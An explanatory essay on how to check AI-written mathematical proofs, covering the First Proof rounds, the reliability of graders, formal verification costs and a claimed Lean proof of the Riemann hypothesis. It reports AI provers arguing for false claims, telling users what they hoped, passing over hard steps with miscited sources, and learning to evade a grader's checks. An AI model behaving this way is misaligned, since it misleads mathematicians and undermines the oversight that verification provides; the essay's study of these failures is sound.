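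The June round was much stricter. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked mathematicians for problems they had solved but not yet published, with proofs of at most eight pages. An expert refereed each human solution. The organizers then tried the problems on several leading models, with a 30-minute limit, and the models solved none of the ten that made the final list. The organizers ran the four competing systems themselves, giving each one attempt of up to 24 hours. One answer was missing because of a technical fault, which left 39 to grade.

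Thirty specialists met at Harvard for two days to read them. The organizers had replaced each system's name with an animal's, so that a referee knew an answer only as the work of Ocelot or Badger. At least two referees read each answer, gave the most weight to correctness, and chose one of four verdicts:

1. Essentially flawless
2. Requires minor revisions
3. Requires major revisions
4. Should be rejected

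The first two counted as a pass. If a proof had a gap, the referees had to judge whether a mathematician in the field could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction. If so, the revision was minor. This is a sensible way to define a fixable error, and it means that a proof with mistakes could still pass.

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer, and two more received one that needed major revisions. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved six or seven, while OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four or five, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. The counts are ranges because some answers were on the border between needing minor and major revisions. So ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which many mathematicians could use at the time, failed at least half the problems. But the organizers had deliberately kept problems that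 other models couldn't solve, so its error rate on ordinary lemmas was probably much lower.

Abouzaid and colleagues found that AI systems tended to do best on problems that resembled results already in the literature. Three systems solved a problem about paper Möbius bands by adapting the published proof of a similar theorem, in several cases without citing it. A referee might reasonably be more suspicious of an AI proof in an area where there is little to adapt. The time people had needed to solve a problem did not reliably predict where the systems would fail. Three specialists had spent four or five weeks on a question about a randomly disturbed heat equation, and one system solved it by a new route that impressed the referees. Larry Guth's problem on maps between four-dimensional rectangles had taken him about two weeks, working a third of the time, and no system made substantial progress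 on it.

In October the organizers changed the scoring so that referees gave each answer a correctness score from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as correct. A blank answer, or one that its solver described as only partial, scored 0. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this scoring makes the work of reading a wrong proof part of the evaluation.

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
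| Who ran the AI systems | The entrants | The organizers | The organizers |
| Maximum length of the human proofs | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who judged the answers | Mathematicians in an online discussion | 30 experts, at least two per answer | 30 experts, two or three per answer |
| Best system | No formal grades | ProofCouncil, 6 or 7 of 10 | ProofCouncil, 9 of 10 |
| OpenAI's model by itself | No formal grades | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, 4 or 5 of 10 | GPT-6 Astra, 7 of 10 |

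The results suggest rapid progress, but *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the June and October rounds, since both the problems and the scoring changed. Seven successes on only ten problems are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Results also varied widely by system. Figures in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* show that the five October systems together had 23 successes out of a possible 50, and that Humanize, which used open-weight models, had none.

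### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

First Proof's contributors stated their problems carefully. Many of the questions Paul Erdős left behind are looser, and Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia often found a reading that made them easy. Late in 2025 Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. Its verifier let through 212 answers, and mathematicians could reach a clear verdict on 200:

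| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to what Erdős meant | 50 | 25% |
| Meaningfully correct | 13 | 6.5% |

Feng and colleagues combine the last two rows and report that 63 answers, or 31.5%, were technically correct. Checking only whether each argument was valid would give a success rate nearly five times as high as checking whether it solved the problem.

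A kernel could have rejected the 137 flawed answers, but it would have accepted the 50 in the middle row if the formal statements had contained the same misreadings. An expert in the field might recognize an answer based on a misreading at once, because a problem open for decades is unlikely to have a three-line solution.

These were hard problems and the model is a year old, so 68.5% would be a poor estimate for current systems. But the figure does show that a verifier's approval can be weak evidence that an answer is correct when most of the answers it receives are wrong.

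### How well do human graders do?

Referees do not guarantee that a paper is correct. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) lists five functions of refereeing and argues that, for long proofs, referees are least able to guarantee correctness, the function the public has in mind. A reviewer who turned down a paper by the essay's author admitted this. According to the essay, a proof assistant performs only one of the five functions, checking correctness, and part of a second.

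Experts can take years to settle whether a proof is correct. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture, which states that every odd number greater than 5 is a sum of three primes. He then found problems, believed he had fixed them, and eventually had an argument of more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine reports that a formal version passed its check on November 10, 2026.

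The same column reports that Axiom found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. Human referees had presumably read most of those papers before publication, and many specialists had used them since. A small mistake in an AI-written paper is therefore not unusual compared with the published literature, and a fair comparison with human-written papers would count fatal errors separately from minor ones.

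Researchers can measure graders' reliability more directly by giving the same proof to two of them. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck et al., 2025) contains more than 5,000 AI-written proofs that people graded as correct or incorrect. Two people graded some of these proofs, and they agreed about 90% of the time. If each grader errs independently with probability e, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so a 10% disagreement rate implies an e of about 5%. The true error rate could be higher, because two graders may overlook the same subtle gap and agree on the wrong verdict.

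Most of the proofs in that collection answer contest problems, which are short and have published solutions. Experts have more to disagree about in research proofs. *RMA* (2026), which presents an AI system for research mathematics, assigned at least three experts to each problem from First Proof's February round. It labeled an answer correct or incorrect only if all of them agreed, and "inconclusive" otherwise. This is more honest than a majority vote, which would accept a proof even if one of three experts had found a real gap that the other two missed.

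### How well do model graders do?

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model that Dekoninck and colleagues tested as a judge, matched the human verdict about 85% of the time, close to the 90% rate at which people agreed with each other. But accuracy can be misleading. If only 5% of proofs are wrong, a grader that approves every proof is 95% accurate but catches none of the wrong ones. To know how much to trust a grader's approval, readers need both its miss rate (the share of wrong proofs it accepts) and its false alarm rate (the share of correct proofs it rejects).

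Model graders tend to err toward acceptance. *QEDBench* (2026) found that four models scored university-level proofs 0.18 to 0.36 higher on average than human graders did, with Llama 4 Maverick the most generous. Human graders gave the best prover an average score of 0.91, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.50 on graph theory. A grader that added 0.36 would raise that 0.50 to 0.86 and hide most of the difference between them.

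Google DeepMind's *IMO-Bench* (2025) reports more encouraging results for models' average scores. The averages from its automatic grader correlated with those from human graders at 0.96 on an easier set of problems and 0.93 on a harder one. Overly generous and overly harsh marks can cancel in an average, so a grader may rank models very well and still be unreliable on a single proof, and a mathematician with one new theorem cares about the grade for that proof.

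The DeepMind grader also saw a reference solution and marking guidelines for each problem. So did some of the graders in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), which were told to compare each proof with a correct solution and score it from 0 to 7. A new theorem has no reference solution or marking guidelines, so these tests probably overstate how well the same model would judge research.

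Sometimes a model grades a result without assessing its proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* tested its system on the October First Proof problems and had a second model compare the results with the published answers. The paper describes these as comparisons of statements, not reviews of proofs, so a bad proof of the right answer would pass.

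*Hard2Verify* (2025) asked models to judge individual steps in answers to difficult recent contest problems, and checked their judgments against labels people had made by hand. A few of the strongest models did well, but weaker ones approved most steps, including wrong ones. Judging single steps is a harder test than giving one verdict on a whole proof, because a grader can't reach the right verdict for a bad reason.

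For research mathematics, the referee reports from First Proof provide a small set of reliable labels. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the June answers into a test for graders. On the organizers' advice, it left out one of the four systems because each of its proofs contained so many errors. That is reasonable, since a grader gets too much credit for rejecting obviously wrong proofs and learns nothing useful from doing so. But that leaves about 30 proofs, which is too few to measure a low miss rate. A grader that caught ten out of ten wrong proofs could still have a true miss rate of 25%.

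The researchers had to block GitHub and the First Proof website and inspect the sites their graders visited, because the referee reports were online. They also added a separate step in which the grader checks whether the proof addresses the assigned problem. This would help with answers like Aletheia's, and it takes little work because the grader only has to compare two statements.

### Proving things that are false

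A prover's confidence is poor evidence that its proof is valid. *BrokenMath* (2025) altered contest problems to make their claims false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model in the study, produced an argument for the false claim 29% of the time.

Newer models may do better, but the risk of a model "proving" a false statement is greater in research than in contests, where students can safely assume that what they're asked to prove is true. A mathematician who asks a model to prove her conjecture doesn't know whether it's true, and a model that assumes it is will give her the answer she hoped for. She is then a bad judge of the argument because she already believed the conclusion.

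Changing how the question is asked helps a little. Several of the June First Proof problems were phrased as "Is there…?" or "prove or disprove", which gave no hint of the answer. A mathematician can also ask a model to prove a statement and, separately, to prove its negation. If it returns a persuasive proof of each, at least one is wrong, and the persuasiveness of the model's proofs is weak evidence on this question. If both proofs were formal, a sound kernel would reject at least one of them.

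### Errors that are easy to miss

Referees in the June round repeatedly reported that AI answers covered the routine parts of an argument in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest step. Some answers asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", and others cited papers that did not contain the result they were cited for.

This is an awkward combination for a reader. Pages of correct calculation build confidence just before the step that deserves the most suspicion.

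A misapplied theorem is particularly hard to notice. Suppose a proof defines a continuous function on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, then cites the extreme value theorem to choose a point where the function is largest. The theorem requires an interval that includes its endpoints, which this one does not. For example, f(x) = x gets arbitrarily close to 1 on this interval but has no largest value. Mathematics students learn the endpoint condition, but a tired reader can still forget to check it because the theorem is familiar.

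In research, a proof may cite Lemma 4.7 of a paper the referee has never read, and that lemma may hold only for compact spaces, or only when a certain number is odd. To catch a misuse, the referee has to find the paper, read the lemma's conditions and confirm that the proof meets each one. People skip this work because it is dull and almost always turns up nothing wrong. The June systems included tools meant to check citations, but the organizers still found many failures.

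An unstated hypothesis is even harder to spot. Dividing by a − b, for example, requires a and b to be different. If a proof omits that condition, nothing on the page is false, and the reader has to notice what is missing. Nearly all the omissions that Browning and colleagues found in *Annals* papers were trivial, but in an AI-written proof the excluded case may be the difficult one.

Lean deals with both kinds of error the same way. An author must prove that the interval is closed and bounded in order to apply the extreme value theorem, and that a − b isn't zero in order to cancel it. If either proof is missing, the code does not compile.

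### How much is a grader's approval worth?

Suppose that a share w of the proofs a grader receives are wrong, that its miss rate is m, and that its false alarm rate is f. It accepts a share wm of all proofs by mistake and a share (1 − w)(1 − f) correctly. By Bayes' theorem, the proportion of accepted proofs that are wrong is:

> wm / (wm + (1 − w)(1 − f))

Take a grader with a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 10%. On an even mix of right and wrong proofs it would be 85% accurate, like the best judge on the Open Proof Corpus. For every 1,000 proofs, it gives these results:

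| Wrong proofs among the 1,000 | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that are wrong | Rejected proofs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 140 | 270 | 34% | 5% |
| 300 | 60 | 630 | 8.7% | 23% |
| 50 | 10 | 855 | 1.2% | 70% |
| 10 | 2 | 891 | 0.2% | 93% |

The first row is close to Aletheia's record on the Erdős problems, and the second matches GPT-6 Astra's on the October First Proof problems. With the same grader, approval is much stronger evidence that a proof is correct in the second case, because the prover is better. To judge how far to trust an approved paper, a reader therefore needs to know both the grader's error rates and how often the prover is wrong on problems of that difficulty, which is rarely known for a new theorem.

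The last column suggests that the grader's objections become less reliable as provers improve. When provers are bad, nearly every objection is justified. Once only 5% of proofs are wrong, 70% of the rejected proofs are correct, so anyone who follows up the objections will spend most of their time checking correct proofs. They may reasonably start to ignore the grader, and then the errors it does catch will get through.

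The table also assumes that the grader's miss rate stays at 20% as provers improve. It probably rises, because better provers stop making the obvious mistakes first, and a prover trained against a grader learns to avoid the mistakes that grader notices. Suppose the share of wrong proofs falls from 30% to 10%, while the miss rate rises from 20% to 80%. Out of 1,000 proofs, the grader then accepts 80 wrong ones and 810 correct ones, so 9.0% of the accepted proofs are wrong, slightly more than the 8.7% before.

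A proof checker avoids this difficulty because its miss rate for invalid steps, m, is close to zero. If m is 0, the formula gives 0 whatever w is, so a reader needs to know nothing about the prover. This result covers only whether the proof is valid, not what the formal statement means.

Small error rates also add up when results depend on each other. In the third row, an accepted proof has about a 1.2% chance of being wrong. If a new theorem relies on 50 such results and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 44%. At the error rate in the last row, it is still about 11%. OpenAI's withdrawn papers are a small example of this dependence, with two papers relying on one construction. When there isn't time to formalize everything, it makes sense to start with the results that many others depend on.

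## What each kind of checking costs

Before AI systems could help, both kinds of checking took a lot of work, and mathematicians tried both on the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a pyramid of stacked cannonballs, which fills about 74% of it. Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998, and referees spent years on it without fully certifying it. While they worked, Hales began organizing a formal proof, which took even longer.

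### The Kepler conjecture

The proof was hard to referee because so much of it was computation. It shows that any counterexample would match one of a finite list of graphs, then rules out every graph on the list. Computers generated the list, ruled out the graphs and proved about a thousand inequalities used in the argument. Referees could follow the text but could not redo the calculations by hand.

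Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that a panel of twelve referees worked on his proof for years until they "became exhausted and quit". The full proof appeared nearly eight years after he submitted it. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) quotes Jeffrey Lagarias's account of the review, in which the referees found every specific claim they checked to be essentially correct and ended with "a strong degree of conviction" that the approach was right. The journal published the proof without the referees' complete certification.

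Hales announced the formal proof project in 2003, and his team finished it in 2014. It took about 20 work-years and half a million lines of code. Some of that time went into new mathematics. Each week Hales asked himself whether to improve the argument or formalize it as it stood, and until shortly before the end, improving it was the better choice. The team corrected hundreds of small errors. The most serious error they report was in the published proof of a key estimate, so the referees had missed it.

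Once the formal proof existed, checking it took comparatively little effort. The main part takes about five hours on a laptop. Two of the three large computations take less than a day each, and the third, which verifies the inequalities, takes about 5,000 processor-hours. At least three groups have run the whole check. Repeating the refereeing would have required finding more experts willing to spend years on it.

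### How AI changed the price

In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved which packing of balls is densest in eight dimensions, and she and four colleagues soon did the same for 24. In March 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan began to formalize the eight-dimensional proof. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project had about 20,000 lines when Math, Inc.'s AI system, Gauss, finished it in five days. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) says the team had expected to need six more months. Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional proof in two weeks, using only the published paper.

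| Theorem | Who wrote the formal proof | Time | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | People | About 20 work-years | 500,000 |
| Sphere packing, dimension 8 | People, then Gauss | About two years, then five days | 80,000, later 60,000 |
| Sphere packing, dimension 24 | Gauss | Two weeks | About 120,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Claude | 11 days | 13 million |

The two sphere packing proofs together reached 500,000 lines before Math, Inc. used Gauss to cut them to about 200,000. Hales gives these totals for the 24-dimensional proof alone. Scientific American reports about 120,000 lines for that proof, which fits the company's account better.

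Buzzard received £1 million for a five-year project on Fermat's Last Theorem. He had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, whereas Claude proved all of it. In the Xena Project's *FLT* (2026), he wonders whether Anthropic spent more than he did. Anthropic says the model produced about six billion tokens, or word fragments. At an assumed price of $50 per million tokens, that output would cost about $300,000, not counting what the agents read.

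Smaller projects cost much less. Agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes.

These prices leave out the human groundwork and the later cleanup. Gauss had a detailed plan and years of the team's code for the eight-dimensional proof, and the Fermat proof builds on Mathlib and includes 106 files adapted from earlier projects. Hariharan and colleagues wanted code that other people could read and reuse, but found it easier to generate the eight-dimensional proof than to cut it from 80,000 lines to 60,000. Jeremy Avigad, in *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026), calls the formalization on its own "close to worthless", because nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem. That is fair for a result experts have already accepted, but a formal proof of a new AI-written theorem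 may provide the only good evidence that it is true.

### Why AI-written proofs are so long

The de Bruijn factor is the size of a formal proof divided by the size of the informal original, usually after compressing both files so that blank lines and formatting have little effect. *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) gives 4 as a typical value and describes 10 as not unusual. Its formal proof was slightly shorter than the original paper, because Isabelle's library already contained the background theory and automatic tools filled in many steps.

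Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages, so Claude wrote about 100,000 lines of Lean for each page. This overstates how much longer the formal proof is, because Wiles could cite earlier work that Claude had to prove. Buzzard describes the formalized material as thousands of pages. The ratio would be 6,500 lines per page if it was 2,000 pages, or 2,600 if it was 5,000. The formal Kepler proof has about 1,700 lines for each page of the 300-page text it was based on. Much of the length of Claude's proof therefore comes from how much mathematics the theorem needs, but the proof also contains a lot of waste.

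Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes Claude's own assessment of the code. About two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. A fifth of the lines in those files are verbatim copies, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. Another 31% of the bytes are automatically generated text that keeps each proof's surroundings stable. The duplication arose because each agent proved its theorem in isolation, relying only on the statements of the results it cited, so that many agents could work at once. An agent that needed a small fact often wrote a new proof of it.

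Gauss wrote proofs in a similar way. Hariharan and colleagues found that some were hundreds of lines long, and that others separately proved trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2 or special cases of theorems already in Mathlib.

The same tendency shows up in entire libraries. Asher and Pellegrino (2026), in *Lean Census*, counted inline claims, which are facts that an author states and proves in the middle of a longer proof. This theorem has two:

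```lean
theorem sum_sq_nonneg (a b : ℤ) : 0 ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  have ha : 0 ≤ a ^ 2 := sq_nonneg a
  have hb : 0 ≤ b ^ 2 := sq_nonneg b
  exact add_nonneg ha hb
```

No other proof can use `ha` or `hb`. Anyone who needs either fact elsewhere has to prove it again, unless someone turns it into a named lemma. Four AI-written libraries averaged between 0.81 and 3.22 inline claims per theorem, while Mathlib and two other human-written libraries averaged between 0.21 and 0.64. The median proof was 22 to 49 tokens long in the AI-written libraries and 10 to 17 in the human-written ones.

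Part of this difference may come from what the code is for. One-off proofs in an archive kept by Mathlib's community average 0.89 inline claims, much like the tidier AI-written libraries. AI-written proofs can also be short. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) notes that more than a third of the proofs by the first language-model prover for Lean were shorter than Mathlib's own, and that a model trained to simplify proofs cut the length of proofs on competition problems by more than half.

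Extra length makes a proof slower to check and harder to maintain, but no less trustworthy, since the kernel checks every line by the same rules.

### Running the check

Buzzard could compile the Fermat code only on the 96-core machine that Anthropic lent him, where it took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib. According to Claude's assessment, a complete build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a similar machine, or at most 563 core-hours. That is about a ninth of the processor time for the Kepler inequalities, although today's cores are faster. At an assumed rent of $6 an hour, the build would cost about $35. A university could easily afford that, but a skeptic with only a laptop has to rely on someone else's report.

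Keeping the code usable takes more work. When Anthropic moved the proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs. Anyone who only wants to recheck the theorem can avoid these repairs by using the old version of Lean. But building on the proof requires it to work with current versions of Lean and Mathlib, so somebody must keep repairing it.

### Reading the statements

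A person has to read very little to check the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The formal statement fits on one line and uses only familiar definitions, and comparator can confirm that the 13 million lines prove it. Claude also had to define modular curves, Galois representations and much else that Mathlib lacked. Nobody has to read those definitions to believe the final theorem, because a mistake in one of them can't change what the theorem's statement means.

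Someone who wants to use an intermediate result has to read its exact statement, because the proof contains restricted versions of famous theorems by Ribet, Mazur and others. Its documentation warns against citing any of them as the general theorem. There is also much more to read when the main statement itself needs new definitions, as with the classification of finite simple groups, where they take up 5,600 lines.

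*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform that Claude's agents used, which is designed to limit this reading. For an audited project, people check the main theorem, the definitions behind it and a few milestone lemmas before any agent starts work. Agents may then add any number of unaudited intermediate lemmas. A separate AI agent translates each audited statement back into ordinary mathematics, but the person in charge must still confirm each one individually. An automated audit cited in the paper gives reason for this requirement, since it found that only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to what they were supposed to express.

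### Reading the proofs instead

Checking a prose proof requires no new library, but an expert has to read all of it. In the June round of First Proof, thirty specialists spent two days on 39 AI-written answers, or about a day and a half of expert time per answer. At that rate, checking the roughly 430 papers that OpenAI released without Lean code would take about 660 days of expert work, and probably more, because research papers are often longer than those answers. The First Proof organizers paid their graders and brought them together in one place, whereas review of a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American, though much of that is presumably waiting.

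Few people are qualified to grade AI-generated solutions, and they don't seem to enjoy it. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, called it "kind of a painful, thankless task". A referee of a paper written by a person can at least expect to learn from a colleague's ideas, and the colleague may return the favor.

A reader may need as long to reject a wrong proof as to accept a correct one. A prize of 100,000 marks for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in 1908, attracted 621 incorrect attempts in its first year. If entrants had been able to submit formal proofs of a fixed statement, a computer could have rejected all 621 without anyone reading them. Expert attention can also be very effective when it goes to a proof that merits it. Several mathematicians had been checking Wiles's first version for two months when one of them asked the question that exposed its gap.

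The two methods leave the work to different people. A prose proof can leave steps for readers to fill in, and an AI company that publishes hundreds of papers leaves that work to mathematicians it doesn't employ. Whoever produces a formal proof has to fill in every step before the checker will accept it. Readers still have to check the statement, but the producer does most of the remaining work. That seems fairer when the producer has plenty of computing power and readers have little time.

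### What one mathematician can do

Taylor took his Lean course in the fall of 2025. In February 2026 a collaborator, Jaume de Dios Pont, suggested using language models to formalize their papers, and within a month two of their joint papers were in Lean. At first the process was difficult and the code very poor, but both have improved greatly. More than a dozen people in Taylor's research community have now verified papers of their own. One of them, Lukas Liehr, had never used Lean before March and has since produced several million lines with AI.

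Taylor also uses Lean while a paper is in progress. A paper of more than 100 pages on partial differential equations may have five or six largely separate parts that must fit together at the end. Formalizing a finished part gives him a "checkpoint", so he can take more risks with the others without worrying that the foundation is wrong.

An author is well placed to check the formal statements because he already knows what his theorem should mean. Taylor only had to learn enough Lean to check them, while an outside referee would also have to learn the mathematics. But Taylor also needed access to a leading AI model, and his experience may not carry over to every field. Mathematicians in areas such as symplectic geometry would first need many definitions that Mathlib lacks. Readers also have to trust that the author checked the statements honestly, or check them again.

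### How the costs grow

Suppose AI systems prove 100 theorems in one field, each with a 50-line formal statement. If all the theorems use the same 2,000 lines of new definitions, experts have to read 7,000 lines. If each theorem has its own 2,000 lines of definitions, they have to read 205,000. Doubling the length of every proof roughly doubles the computing but doesn't change how much experts have to read, because a computer checks the proofs. If the same theorems come as 20-page prose papers, experts have to read 2,000 pages, and doubling the length of the proofs adds nearly 2,000 more.

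The cost of machine checking grows mainly with the amount of computing, which companies can buy, while the human work grows with the number of distinct claims and definitions. Sharing definitions limits that work, but only if someone has reviewed them. Mathlib had more than 2,600 contributions waiting in mid-2026, and its rules require contributors to understand everything an AI system writes for them. Tau Ceti, which AI systems write with little or no line-by-line human review, already has nearly three times as many lines as Mathlib.

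## Can a theorem be accepted before anyone understands its proof?

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities announced their "full confidence" that it was correct.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. If it is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays about as close to its expected value as possible. Thousands of published results assume it.

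### Code without a paper

Alpöge published a four-page note and an archive of Lean code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files, about 17 million uncommented lines, and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The note describes the mathematics only in fragments, and Alpöge admits in it that he has not mastered large parts of the argument.

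Alpöge also wrote that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that he had chosen not to publish it. The mathematician Thomas Bloom said that this length surprised him more than the claim did. Three days later, Alpöge admitted that the figure was a joke. The real length is about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

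The release came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Alpöge denies that the timing was cynical. Anyone would have reason to discount a company's announcements in the week it goes public, but readers didn't have to take Anthropic's word for the proof.

### The first day of checks

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, posted results as his checks finished. By 22:05 UTC on the day of the release, Sutherland had these:

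| Check | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors | Finished at 16:43 UTC |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only the three standard ones | Not given |
| Compare 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical, byte for byte | Not given |
| Replay every module through Lean's kernel | Accepted | Finished at about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda, on the exported proof | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
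| con-leche (newer version), on the exported proof | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| con-leche, comparing the five statements with the challenge file | All five match | Finished at 21:19 UTC |
| lean4lean, module by module | Accepted | Finished at about 21:55 UTC |
| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean | Declined | Not given |
| Lean's kernel in two modes, on the exported proof | Still running | No verdict yet |
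| comparator, from start to finish | Still running | Statements and axioms had passed |

The exported proof is a text file of about 62 gigabytes. Anyone whose computer has roughly 100 gigabytes of memory can download it and rerun comparator without compiling Alpöge's code. Con-leche needs only about 50 gigabytes of memory and checks the whole proof in under four minutes.

The two declined runs are no evidence for or against the proof. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean stopped without a verdict because they met a type they did not support. Lean4lean could not finish checking five modules at first because they needed more computation than its default settings allow. It accepted all five when Sutherland raised the limit.

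The unfinished runs mattered more because, Maier reports, some of the code skips the checks that Lean normally makes before a definition or proof reaches the kernel. This is legitimate, but it leaves the kernel as the only safeguard, and Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture had got past Lean in a similar way. Kevin Buzzard said he was waiting for the comparator run. The Lean and Mathlib communities' certificate of November 21 lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof, but Maier still described those runs as unfinished on the morning of November 22. The disagreement has little effect on the case for the proof, because the same kernel had already accepted every module and several other checkers had accepted the export.

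A skeptic might also notice that Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also used Claude Code when he compiled the proof and replayed it independently. But Claude only launched the checkers, which are ordinary programs, and both men published enough for others to repeat the work. By the time of the certificate, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file.

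### Reading the hypothesis in Lean

The statement that needed human judgment is short. This version is equivalent to Mathlib's, with arrows for the assumptions and a comment on each line:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ,                            -- for every complex number s,
    riemannZeta s = 0 →               -- if the zeta function is 0 at s,
    (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →    -- s is not a trivial zero,
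    s ≠ 1 →                           -- and s is not 1,
    s.re = 1 / 2                      -- then the real part of s is 1/2
```

The formula begins with the assumption that the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s = a + bi. When a is greater than 1, the zeta function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …. For other values of s this sum does not converge, so mathematicians use the only smooth extension of the function to the rest of the complex numbers, apart from 1.

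The next condition excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros because they have long understood why the zeta function is 0 there. The formula has n + 1 because n can be 0. Leaving out the "+ 1" would also have excluded s = 0, but this would have been harmless because the zeta function is −1/2 there.

The condition that s is not 1 deals with one of Lean's conventions. At s = 1 the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, and no smooth extension supplies a value. Mathlib's version still returns a number there, much as Lean returns 0 for 1/0. If that number were 0, then 1 would count as a zero with real part 1, and the formal statement would be false for a reason unrelated to primes. Mathlib's value is about −0.98, so the condition is unnecessary, but including it means readers don't have to check that value.

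The conclusion is that the real part of s is 1/2. Lean treats this 1/2 as a real number because `s.re` is one. If 1 and 2 were natural numbers, Lean would evaluate 1/2 as 0.

That leaves the definition of `riemannZeta`, which Mathlib constructs indirectly. A reader doesn't need to study the construction, because Mathlib also contains proofs that the function equals the infinite sum when the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function on the complex numbers other than 1 has both properties.

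Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this definition, and it was in Mathlib before Alpöge released his proof, so he had not chosen it to make his theorem easier. Volunteers also combined the proof with an earlier formalization to obtain Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the hypothesis and doesn't mention complex numbers. It states that the divisors of any whole number n above 5040 add up to less than e^γ n ln ln n, where γ is about 0.577. For 10,080, the sum is 39,312 and the bound is about 39,877. Someone who distrusts Mathlib's zeta function can read this statement instead. According to Maier, it has passed a full comparator run.

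### Theorems that needed a fresh reading

Alpöge released four more theorems, and he and Claude had to supply their statements. One is the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. A Dirichlet L-function is like the zeta function but multiplies each term by a coefficient from a repeating pattern. The pattern 1, 0, −1, 0, for example, gives 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …. Mathematicians use these functions to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ….

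Replacing the zeta function in Mathlib's definition with another Dirichlet L-function, and changing nothing else, would produce a false statement. The example above is 0 at −1, −3, −5 and so on, and the definition does not exclude those points. The L-function that keeps only the odd terms of the zeta function, 1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + …, equals (1 − 2⁻ˢ) times the zeta function, so it has extra zeros wherever 2ˢ = 1, all with real part 0. Mathematicians usually avoid both problems by considering only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. An author could also make the theorem too weak, for example by accidentally covering only some of the coefficient patterns.

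These statements are still easy to check by the standards of research mathematics, because the challenge file that contains them imports only Mathlib. But somebody has to read them, and Rubinstein published an explanation of why they express the intended claims. The Lean and Mathlib communities' certificate mentions only the Riemann hypothesis itself. The name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" can also mislead, because mathematicians often use it for much broader families of L-functions than Alpöge's theorems cover.

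### A prose proof of the same length

Suppose Alpöge had released only the 60,000 pages of prose. At 20 pages a day, roughly the pace Thurston estimated for specialists, one person would need 3,000 days, or about 12 working years, to read the proof, and nobody specializes in all the branches of number theory it uses.

Dividing the pages among 3,000 specialists would not solve the problem, because whoever read page 40,000 would need to know exactly what the earlier pages had established, and prose is rarely that precise. In Lean, every lemma has a formal statement, so one program can check a proof while another checks the lemmas that proof cites. Con-leche could therefore divide the work among 64 threads.

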